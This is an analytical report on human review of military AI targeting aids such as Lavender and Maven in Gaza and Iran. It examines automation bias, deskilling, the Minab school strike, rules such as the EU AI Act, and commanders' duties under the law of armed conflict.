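Research on chatbot users mostly concerns how they rely on the tool in the moment. In March 2026, Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* described Wharton research in which people spent less and less time checking a language model's answers, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". In the same article, Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write an Air Force Research Laboratory paper, fears that the models' step-by-step style will discourage experienced analysts from using the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. Neither shows that people have lost a skill, since someone who stops checking may still be able to check, at least for a while.

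Pilots have used automation for much longer, and their experience suggests that some skills last better than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Checking a target file is much more like this kind of thinking than like controlling an aircraft by hand. The study was small, and without earlier measurements of the same pilots it cannot show how much skill each had lost.

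### From the clinic to the targeting staff

The argument that decision aids will deskill targeting staffs depends on several steps, and the evidence for some is stronger than for others. The first step is that people stop doing the task themselves. This is likely where an army uses the time saved to process more targets. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks of any conflict, staffs are running through their target lists and demanding more. But commanders could choose to use the time for practice instead.

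For analysts to lose the skill to check the tool, that skill must also fade without practice. The Polish study and the pilots make this plausible, but their tasks differ from an analyst's. A doctor looks for a growth on a screen, and a laboratory can later confirm what it was. An analyst judges a truck from its movements, intercepted calls and a few poor images, and may never learn whether the judgement was right. People learn less from practice without feedback, so the analyst may have less skill to lose than the doctor and would be slower to notice losing it.

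The weakest step in this argument is the claim that the skill people lose is the one they need to check the tool. Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors found adenomas without the tool, not how well they caught its mistakes. An analyst who reviews marked clips all day still practises judging what the software has marked. She might stay good at rejecting a bread van that it has wrongly marked while getting worse at finding a launcher, or a family, that it has missed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, warns that staff who rely on AI gradually shift "from thinking to supervising outputs". It is an open question whether someone can supervise well for years without doing the thinking, and the answer may differ between catching false marks and catching omissions.

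Finally, the loss of skill matters only if nothing else makes up for it. The tool may improve faster than its reviewers' skills decline, or a colleague with other sources may catch what the analyst now misses. In peacetime, staff may get little targeting practice even without the tool, so an army that used the software to generate realistic exercises could leave its staff better trained than before.

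Long-term studies of military staffs could settle much of this, but published ones are hard to find. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the US Army has experimented with generative AI in planning for several years, but that its true effect on human thinking and decisions is "unexplored". Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, describe "measurable cognitive effects" as users grow less critical of tools that perform well, but give no measurements. The evidence justifies testing targeting staffs for deskilling, but it is too weak to predict how much will occur.

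### Who is watching for it

Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, has said that people who use AI more will use their brains "in a different way" and must stay able to criticise what it shows them. In an August 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, Emelia Probasco of CSET examines how growing use of AI could affect military decisions and human judgement as the Pentagon builds more capable systems into operations and training. Their use in training matters because recruits could learn the job with the tool already in place.

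Washington Technology found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users sharp or even monitoring AI's effects on them. The former official, who had worked on deploying AI in combat settings, suggested that "maybe that hasn't been put in place" because of the pace and urgency. This is one news report with an unnamed source, and the Pentagon could have unpublished internal studies. But outsiders have no results that would show whether its staffs are keeping their skills.

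The Pentagon has shown more concern about dependence on a supplier. Emil Michael, its research and engineering chief, said in March that military users might come to depend too much on a single untrustworthy tool, meaning Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had declared the company's products a supply-chain risk and was working to replace them while planners still used them. Switching to another model would remove that dependence, but it would not help a planner who had forgotten how to work without a model. The dispute also shows that a staff can lose a tool for reasons other than jamming or technical failure.

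### Why deskilling is harder to regulate than automation bias

A regulator can use planted errors to test for automation bias before an army fields a tool, but deskilling has hardly begun by then. A tool could pass its legal review and every trial with experienced analysts, and still be in use years later, when most of those analysts have left or lost practice. To notice the decline, the army would need a record of how well its analysts did the task unaided before the tool arrived, because it cannot collect that baseline once everyone has used the tool for years.

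Weapons reviews and procurement rules are also written for individual devices, but the loss of skill affects a whole workforce. An analyst who gets out of practice while using one program is still out of practice when the army buys another. If four programs each do a quarter of her old job, reviewers of any one of them may reasonably find that people still do most of the work, even though the four together do all of it. The developer doesn't control how often staff practise, and the commander who could order practice may move to another post before the lack of it has any consequences.

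Ordinary performance figures can hide a loss of skill for as long as the tool works. Suppose a staff used to find 70 of every 100 launchers unaided and now finds 85 with the software, but would find only 50 if the software failed. Its reports would show only the improvement from 70 to 85. The Polish centres could detect the fall in unaided performance only because their trial switched the software off on some days, which gave them unaided examinations to count.

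Armies justify decision aids by saying that a person checks the output, so they cannot treat the skill of checking as obsolete while still counting the check as a safeguard. They can let some other manual skills go, since people have given up many skills to machines and rarely needed them back. Few officers can navigate by the stars, for example, and requiring it would waste training time that could save lives elsewhere.

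## What is known about human review in Gaza and Iran

Israel and the United States both say that people check the output of their decision aids. Outsiders can't watch those people at work, so most of the evidence is testimony, which varies in reliability. Officials speak on the record but have reasons to defend their own forces. A named witness stakes his reputation on his account. An anonymous source may know more and speak more freely, but readers have to rely on the reporter's judgement of that person. Other claims are inferences, which depend on assumptions as well as facts. The best evidence would be computer records of how long each reviewer looked at each target and how many targets they rejected, but neither military has published such records for these wars.

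### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Journalists have described several Israeli programs that suggest targets in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures to bomb, while Lavender marks people. The Conversation describes a third program, Where's Daddy?, which reportedly tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families.

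The main account of Lavender is the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, *‘Lavender’*. According to Common Dreams, he spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. They told him anonymously that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

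Abraham, quoted in Longreads (2024), writes that the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the software had chosen a name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the target was male. The army reportedly knew the software was wrong in about one case in ten.

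If this account is accurate, the officer gave nominal approval, meaning a human signed off without independently checking the recommendation. The officer checked the target's sex, but not whether the target was a fighter. However, the 20-second figure comes from one anonymous person describing a personal habit. The Guardian also published the story, but its reporters spoke to the same sources (SiliconANGLE, 2024), so its report adds little independent confirmation.

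The Israeli military denies the central claim. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", and that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). As official statements, these are good evidence of the military's position and written rules, but weaker evidence of what officers did in practice.

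The two accounts overlap more than they first seem to. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists, and a database that cross-references sources can still produce a list of suspects. The main dispute is whether officers treated Lavender's output as a lead to investigate or as a decision already made. American government spokesman John Kirby said that the government had not verified the report, according to Dawn.

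*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a later analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. An error rate of one in ten might be acceptable for a first list that analysts then check. But if nobody checked the list or reported the mistakes back, the model would keep wrongly listing the same kinds of people.

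### Maven and the war with Iran

The American system is better documented, partly because its makers advertise it. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and Palantir builds the software that staff use, the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how staff can use it to carry out a strike. In 2024 the system drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone footage and mark possible targets with yellow boxes. The user selects a target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program.

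According to CSIS, language models add to this by letting analysts ask questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude models supplied these functions when the war with Iran began, and the military kept using them despite its dispute with the company. An unnamed official at the US agency for satellite intelligence credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition.

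CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the evidence it gives concerns productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This doesn't show how many of the software's mistakes the 20 people caught, and early versions would have made many. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven was about 60 per cent accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The system has improved since then, so those figures are not a reliable guide to its accuracy in the war in Iran.

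The Iran war began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli strikes. In a video on 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". He did not name Maven, and the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* notes that it is missing from Centcom's published fact sheets. But senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

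The language model's role is less certain. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026) relays a Washington Post report in which two anonymous sources said that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets before the war, given their coordinates and ranked them. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that the system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Some later reports said that Claude suggested the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day. These reports seem to confuse the hundreds of suggestions with the number of targets struck, and the Post's sources did not say which suggestions led to strikes.

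In the March video, which DefenseScoop quotes, Cooper said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He later told a Pentagon briefing that "humans are always in the loop", according to New Kerala (2026). These official statements are good evidence that a person formally approved each strike. But Cooper did not say in them how long reviewers had to decide, what they could see besides Maven's output, or how often they rejected a strike.

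### The school at Minab

The fullest account of how the review worked concerns a strike that went wrong on the first day of the war, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The account comes from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Its investigation appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

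The school's site was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and the American targeting database still listed it that way. By 2017 the school was walled off from the base, with separate entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Before the war, staff entered the old classification into Maven along with many others, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day.

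According to the same officials, the order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the school. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and the officials were unsure whether one would have caught the mistake.

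They also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies.

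Three of CNN's sources instead emphasised that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true. Commanders may have bypassed warnings in one system while people later in the process, unaware of those warnings, relied on another system to alert them.

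Even for Minab, then, the evidence that AI helped select the target comes from anonymous sources. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth on 12 March what part Maven had played, and that the Pentagon declined to answer publicly because of the inquiry. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) has the retired general David Petraeus saying he believed that a human had made the final decision. Petraeus is a named source, but he was not describing something he had witnessed.

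The evidence for other individual strikes is weaker. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) includes Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, among the targets struck with Maven's help on the first day. The Decoder attributes his death to Israeli missiles, so Maven, an American system, has at most an alleged role in that strike. Officials have established that AI was used in the campaign against Iran, but not which targets it proposed. In Gaza, even AI's general role in identifying people is disputed.

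### Minutes per target

Dividing the reviewers' combined working minutes in a day by that day's targets gives a rough estimate of how much time they could have had for each target. The number of reviewers in the Iran campaign is not public, so the table below uses the closest available figure, the targeting cell of about 20 people in the army exercises. It assumes that all 20 spend twelve hours a day only on review, and that one person reviews each target. The last column assumes instead that a single commander or legal adviser must approve every target in the same twelve hours.

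| Targets a day | Where the figure comes from | Time per target, 20 reviewers | Time per target, one final approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Lower end of the pace after three weeks | 48 minutes | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 500 | Upper end of the pace after three weeks | 29 minutes | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| 1,000 | First 24 hours of the war | 14 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 5,000 | Claimed capacity of Maven with language models | 3 minutes | 9 seconds |

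The range of 300 to 500 is a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor (2026). It is consistent with the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The figure of 5,000 refers to targets processed, not struck, and comes from a Rudaw opinion piece that attributes it to the Washington Post. The same piece quotes Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, as saying that one person did the targeting work for a thousand sites in two weeks, a job that took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003. A person working twelve hours a day would have had about ten minutes per site. Sankar is a named source, but his company sells the product.

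The table suggests that an army can have enough analysts and still leave the person who approves the targets too little time. Twenty people could give each of 500 targets a serious look, but one person who had to sign for all of them would have less than a minute and a half for each. That person would have to rely on the analysts' findings, and the analysts might be relying on Maven.

At the reported 20 seconds per name, one officer in Gaza could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If one name in ten was wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. But no source claims that officers reviewed the whole list at that speed, and many people on it may never have been attacked.

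None of these figures measures the actual review. Centcom may have had hundreds of reviewers. Staff had probably checked many of the first day's targets long before the war, and several targets on one base could share a file. But reviewers also spend time on candidates they reject, which leaves less for the ones they approve. An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. A reviewer who needs one minute for a missile launcher in the desert can spend much longer on a building in a town.

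Earlier checks may not help if the facts have changed. The Minab compound had been in the database for more than ten years, so somebody might have examined it carefully when the whole site was still a base. More time on the first day would have helped only if the reviewer had looked beyond the old record, for example at a recent satellite image.

### Orders, permissive thresholds or the influence of the tool

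Human review can be weak for a cognitive reason, where the tool has changed how the reviewer thinks through automation bias or lost skill, or for a policy reason, where orders, deadlines, staffing or permissive rules would have produced weak review from almost anyone. If an alert and sceptical newcomer would approve the same targets under the same orders, policy is enough to explain the failure.

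In Gaza, policy could explain nearly everything the officers described. Even a sceptical newcomer might have spent 20 seconds on each name if superiors did not require a check of the intelligence and there was a long list to finish. Even a perfect check would not have prevented some of the reported harm, because confirming that a target was a junior militant would not have protected the civilians near him. One source told the Guardian of having permission to kill 15 to 20 civilians in an attack on a target whom Lavender had ranked low.

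This may also explain why the Israeli soldiers in Shereshevsky's experiments were wary of software, while the officers in Abraham's account quickly approved Lavender's suggestions. People can distrust a tool and still follow it when their superiors have authorised it and want results. Commanders may have set such loose rules because they trusted Lavender too much, which would be a cognitive cause higher in the chain of command. But that is an inference, and they may instead have accepted more mistakes in exchange for more targets.

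The evidence from Minab also points mostly to policy. Political leaders chose the date and scale of the attack, and senior officials reportedly ignored warnings to avoid delaying it. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Neither claims to have seen the review at Minab.

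The best sign of a cognitive cause is that some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence. This resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's simulator, where students missed events because the program had not flagged them. But the students had accurate gauges in front of them, whereas the Centcom staff may have seen nothing that contradicted the database. The staff may also have been misinformed about what Maven could do, and relying on it for that reason would not be automation bias. The inquiry would have to establish what they had learned about Maven, what was on their screens and whether they had time to look elsewhere.

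Neither war provides evidence of deskilling, since no baseline for the staffs' unaided work is public.

The accounts from Gaza and Minab show that a rule requiring human approval can still allow a very weak check. They don't show how much of that weakness came from the tool's effect on reviewers' thinking, which matters for anyone writing a rule. Guaranteeing each reviewer 30 minutes per target would help with a deadline like the one at Centcom, but it would do little if the reviewer spends that time waiting for the software to raise an alarm.

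## Six questions for testing whether a rule covers the risk

When a military rule guarantees "human control", the phrase doesn't show whether the rule helps a reviewer whom the software has swayed, or one who has lost the skill to check it. Six questions make this easier to judge, each based on a way human review can fail. The questions are this reference's own, and no government or court has adopted them.

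The possible scores are yes, partly and no. Whoever scores a rule should be able to quote the clause that supports each score. A duty that readers must infer from general wording earns "partly" at most, because the people it binds can infer something weaker. The invented sample clauses below show roughly what a text must contain for each score.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: does the rule reach tools that only advise? | This rule applies to software that informs or recommends an attack. | This rule applies to such software when it is part of a weapon. | This rule applies to weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. |
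| Recognition: does it name automation bias, deskilling, both or neither? | Users may rely on the tool too much and may lose the skill to work without it. | Users may rely on the tool too much. | Users must understand the risks of AI. |
| Duty: who must do what, and is it binding? | The commander must give reviewers evidence that the tool did not use. | Reviewers must have adequate support. | States are encouraged to preserve human judgement. |
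| Measurement: must person and tool be tested together against a pass mark? | Before a staff uses the tool, its reviewers must catch 80 per cent of planted errors while working with it. | A staff must take part in trials of the tool before using it. | Reviewers must complete a training course. |
| Upkeep: must human performance be checked after fielding? | Reviewers must repeat the test every six months, with the tool and without it. | Reviewers must repeat the test when the software changes. | The developer must monitor the software's accuracy. |
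| Consequence: what follows if control is found weak? | A staff that fails must stop using the tool until it passes. | A staff that fails must report the result. | Commanders remain responsible for their decisions. |

The scores should not be added up. A rule with five yeses that does not reach decision aids does nothing about this risk.

### Scope, recognition and duty

Rules on autonomous weapons often contain strong language about human judgement, but their definitions determine whether that language covers every use of force. A rule that covers only systems that can act by themselves, however strict, does not apply to an officer working through a ranked target list.

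A rule may also cover some decision aids and leave out others. At a summit on military AI in The Hague, Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales told a panel that people later in the process can catch the errors of software that detects objects, but have much less chance when software selects the action (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). That is a reason to regulate recommendations first, but a poor reason to leave out everything else, since apparently nobody at any later stage corrected the outdated record of the Minab school.

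The recognition question treats automation bias and deskilling separately because they need different remedies. A rule gets no credit for mentioning "bias" alone, because in AI rules the word often means that the software treats some groups of people unfairly. A clause on removing bias from training data doesn't address a user's excessive trust in the software.

Naming a problem changes little unless somebody has to act on it, so the duty question is who must act. A text can be binding without being a law. For example, a military directive can bind the staff it addresses. A declaration may bind nobody, even if it is full of firm promises.

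"A human must approve every strike" only requires someone to sign, and the most tempting mistake is to count it as a duty to keep control. The Israeli officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each name would have met this requirement. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned the panel in The Hague about people becoming a "rubber stamp", and asked whether they have the time and information to make the judgements the law demands. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska objected that policy debates treat control as either present or absent, when a user with five hours can do things that a user with one hour cannot. An approval clause therefore gets "no" on duty unless somebody must also give the approver the means to check.

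### Measurement, upkeep and consequence

An army can find a tool accurate in tests, train its staff well and still not know how staff and tool perform together. The students in Skitka's study had an accurate program and still missed many of its failures. CSET therefore recommends looking at the capabilities and limits of person and machine "as a single system".

Training clauses show that people attended a course, but they don't measure whether those people can catch a tool's mistakes. Even Skitka's lesson on automation bias only partly worked. CSET wants an examination for everyone who operates decision aids in lethal operations. That would count as measurement only if candidates had to work with the tool while it made mistakes. A written test would not be enough, since the pilots who shut down an engine on a false alarm could have passed one on engine fires.

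A passing result also goes out of date. People leave and skills may fade. Pavlin pointed out that the surroundings can also change until the system no longer fits them, which the user has to notice. CSET suggests certifying units regularly and sharing their performance figures with analysts. Many rules call for monitoring throughout a system's life, but usually of the software rather than the units using it.

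The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies disagree about deskilling, which could fairly be held against a ban on decision aids. Repeated tests of reviewers' skills need much less evidence to justify them. If the tests show that reviewers have kept their skills, the army will have used some working hours but will have a reason to trust them.

If failure has no consequence, a staff that fails can still approve strikes the next day. CSET proposes that each unit appoint an officer to document the software's flaws and the users' mistakes, much as armed forces already report accidents. This would earn "partly", because a record does not by itself stop anyone using the tool. A clause that holds the commander responsible earns "no", because it may allow punishment after a bad strike, but the same staff can go on using the tool.

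The trigger for the consequence also matters. If the consequence comes only after a reported incident, weak review can continue as long as the tool happens to be right, or as long as nobody discovers that it was wrong about who was in a building.

### The EU AI Act as a worked example

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, is a good text to practise on because it mentions automation bias but does not apply to armies. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety-related parts of certain regulated products or systems for certain listed uses, such as identifying people from their faces at a distance.

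The Act's scope is broad for civilian tools, and its definition of an AI system includes software that produces recommendations. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system remains high-risk even when a person is involved in the decision. The weapons debate, by contrast, leaves a tool out when a person is involved.

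But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems in so far as they are used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change in the text, shows that this year's amendments left the exclusion unchanged. Lawmakers considered public international law the more appropriate framework for military matters, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* sets out. The answer to the scope question is therefore "no" for a targeting tool.

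The word "exclusively" leaves some room for argument. If a fire service and an army use the same mapping program, the words "in so far" suggest that the Act can still apply to the fire service. Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, but this matters more for police and intelligence agencies than for an artillery staff.

The other five questions are still worth asking, because an army could copy the Act's wording into its own orders. The answer on recognition is "partly". Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions, which is exactly what a decision aid does. But the article does not mention deskilling, and it defines automation bias as relying too much on the system's output,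 which fits errors of commission better than errors of omission.

The answer on duty is "yes". The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and override it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Both duties are binding, but neither applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

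Neither article requires anyone to test the overseers working with the system, so the answer on measurement is "no". The closest requirement is that at least two competent people separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Nobody has to find out how many errors these people catch. The July amendment also weakened the Act's general duty on staff knowledge of AI. Organisations must now support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

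The answer on upkeep is also "no". Deployers must monitor the system's operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A lawyer could argue that an overseer who has lost the skill no longer has the "necessary competence", but nobody has to check whether the skill has been lost. The logs might help if they recorded how often people overrode the system, but six months of logs would not be enough to show a decline over five years.

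The answer on consequence is "partly". A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the authorities. That is stronger than a duty to report, but under the article, poor human review does not by itself trigger the duty. The deployer would have to conclude that the overseers' failures made the system itself a risk, and without a test it may never learn of those failures.

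An army that copied these articles would have to tell its reviewers about automation bias and give them authority to override the software, but it could do both without knowing whether they catch the software's mistakes.

### What a published text cannot settle

Secret rules cannot be scored, so the right entry is "unknown". The US Joint Staff's 2026 targeting doctrine is a borderline case, because Bloomberg's reporters have read it but the public has not. A reader can score the passages the reporters quoted, but cannot treat a requirement missing from them as a "no", because it may appear elsewhere in the doctrine.

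Even a public law can leave other documents to define what it requires. The AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and technical standards could define a test for that, with a pass mark. Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the high-risk duties. The European Commission has also not yet issued its promised guidance on meeting the requirements. Its draft guidelines are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards are being developed. The "no" on measurement therefore applies to the articles as they stand, and a good standard could improve that answer.

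A score also doesn't show what people do. In Gaza, officers' accounts differed sharply from the Israeli military's description of its directives. A careful commander may also do more than the rules require, by planting errors and retesting the staff every month, but the next commander could stop.

A rule can score too well on this test, because the questions cover whether there is a pass mark but not whether it is high enough. A rule that let a staff pass after catching one planted error in ten would get a "yes" on measurement and protect hardly anyone. Six yeses would not make a rule humane either, since the test does not cover how many civilian deaths the orders allow.

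## What the law of armed conflict requires of a commander who relies on software

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every attack, whatever technology the attacker uses, so a commander has the same duties with a decision aid as without one. The main treaty on how to conduct attacks is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. More than 170 states have joined it, according to the international lawyer Russell Buchan in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026).

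The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) outlines three basic rules. Distinction allows attackers to target only fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians.

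The most important precaution for decision aids is in Article 57 of the Protocol, which requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. In case of doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school is not in military use. The Protocol does not define doubt as a percentage, so a confidence score of 87 per cent does not settle whether doubt remains.

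Courts judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, even if the result was terrible. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for Danish defence officials, traces this standard to the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic after the Second World War. The judges held that the destruction he ordered was not criminal, because he had acted on his judgement of what he knew. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refined the standard in the case of Stanislav Galić, asking what a "reasonably well-informed person" would have expected while "making reasonable use of the information available". A commander who has a recent satellite image on his system and never opens it could fail that test.

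### Approval after a brief look

Suppose software recommends an attack on a truck beside a warehouse, and a targeting officer reads the summary for 40 seconds and approves it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires feasible checks but sets no minimum time for them, so whether 40 seconds was enough depends on what else the officer could have done. Several states declared on joining the Protocol that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If the truck was about to fire on a town, the officer may have had only 40 seconds. If it had been parked there for three days and a colleague could have found last week's footage in ten minutes, the officer left out a feasible check.

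Armies usually have more time for deliberate targeting, which is planned in advance, than for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear unexpectedly. The Minab school was on a list for a planned attack, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have looked at a newer image.

The officer who gives final approval need not do all the checking. If an analyst has already confirmed the launcher from an independent source, a brief look at the analyst's findings may be enough. But the duty also covers those who plan attacks, and they arguably include a superior who demands 50 approvals a day. That superior could not easily excuse a poor check by citing a lack of time that he had caused.

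Amoroso and colleagues accept that faster targeting is not unlawful in itself, but conclude that the reported practice in Gaza broke the rule on precautions. Their conclusion is persuasive if officers had both the raw intelligence and the time to examine it, but it still depends on anonymous accounts that the Israeli military disputes.

### Better verification, or a substitute for it

An army could answer that the software is part of the verification. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) report in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that supporters expect these tools to make operations more accurate and improve compliance with the law. If a program has compared the truck with six sensors and a register of hospitals, a 40-second summary may reflect more checking than an hour with a paper file. An officer who refused to use such a program might therefore fail to do everything feasible. Trabucco and Larsen add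 that commanders have long relied on technology and human analysts, and that a decision aid's output is one source among several.

If the same software proposed the target and supplied the evidence for it, an officer who reads its summary has seen the claim again without testing it. Trabucco and Larsen acknowledge that users often cannot trace how a decision aid reached a recommendation or confirm that it worked as intended. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on probabilities weakens duties that depend on the circumstances of each attack.

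Lawyers could also disagree about whether a person must do the verifying. On one reading, Article 57 requires an analysis without specifying who or what performs it, so a sufficiently good program could do it alone. *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, instead treats Article 57 as one of the few rules that clearly imply a responsible human. But even a responsible human may rely on others, as commanders do every day. On either reading, it matters whether the officer had good reason to rely on this tool for this kind of target.

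Trabucco and Larsen recommend telling commanders how developers trained and tested a tool and what its risks are. They also argue that a commander must disregard a tool that keeps making errors, even if superiors have ordered its use. This rule is sound, but a commander might not notice the errors because of automation bias or deskilling.

The standard of the reasonable commander could change. Trabucco and Larsen expect accurate tools to lead courts and the public to demand more certainty before an attack. But the standard could also fall, because it depends partly on what competent commanders normally do. If nearly all of them come to approve the software's recommendations after a brief look, a court may find that reasonable.

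### Whether a decision aid needs a weapons review

Article 57 applies when somebody plans or approves an attack. An earlier safeguard, the weapons review, applies when a state develops or acquires equipment. Article 36 of the Protocol, which the ICRC reproduces with a guide for reviewers, covers any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of the new item "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can reject the equipment or set conditions on its use.

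The government experts who prepared for the treaty negotiations already worried about an automated battlefield where soldiers would matter less. Some states wanted an international body to examine new weapons, but the proposal failed, and each state now reviews its own. A committee or a single official may conduct the review, usually in secret. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews.

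The dispute is mainly about whether a decision aid is a "means or method" of warfare, since it does not injure anyone by itself. Buchan uses a common definition of a means of warfare as equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. He concludes that Israel's Gospel and Lavender qualify, even though people make the final decision, while software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC counts decision aids built into weapon platforms as means, and those that influence how forces use weapons as methods. Both would need a review, but states have not systematically addressed the issue.

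Klonowska also favours reviewing these tools. As Trabucco and Larsen summarise it, her test has four conditions: the tool could affect compliance with the law, is integral to military decisions, supplies intelligence to act on, and could contribute to harm on the battlefield. A ranked target list would meet all four. One of her reasons for review is automation bias, so her argument, unusually, connects the review to the user's thinking.

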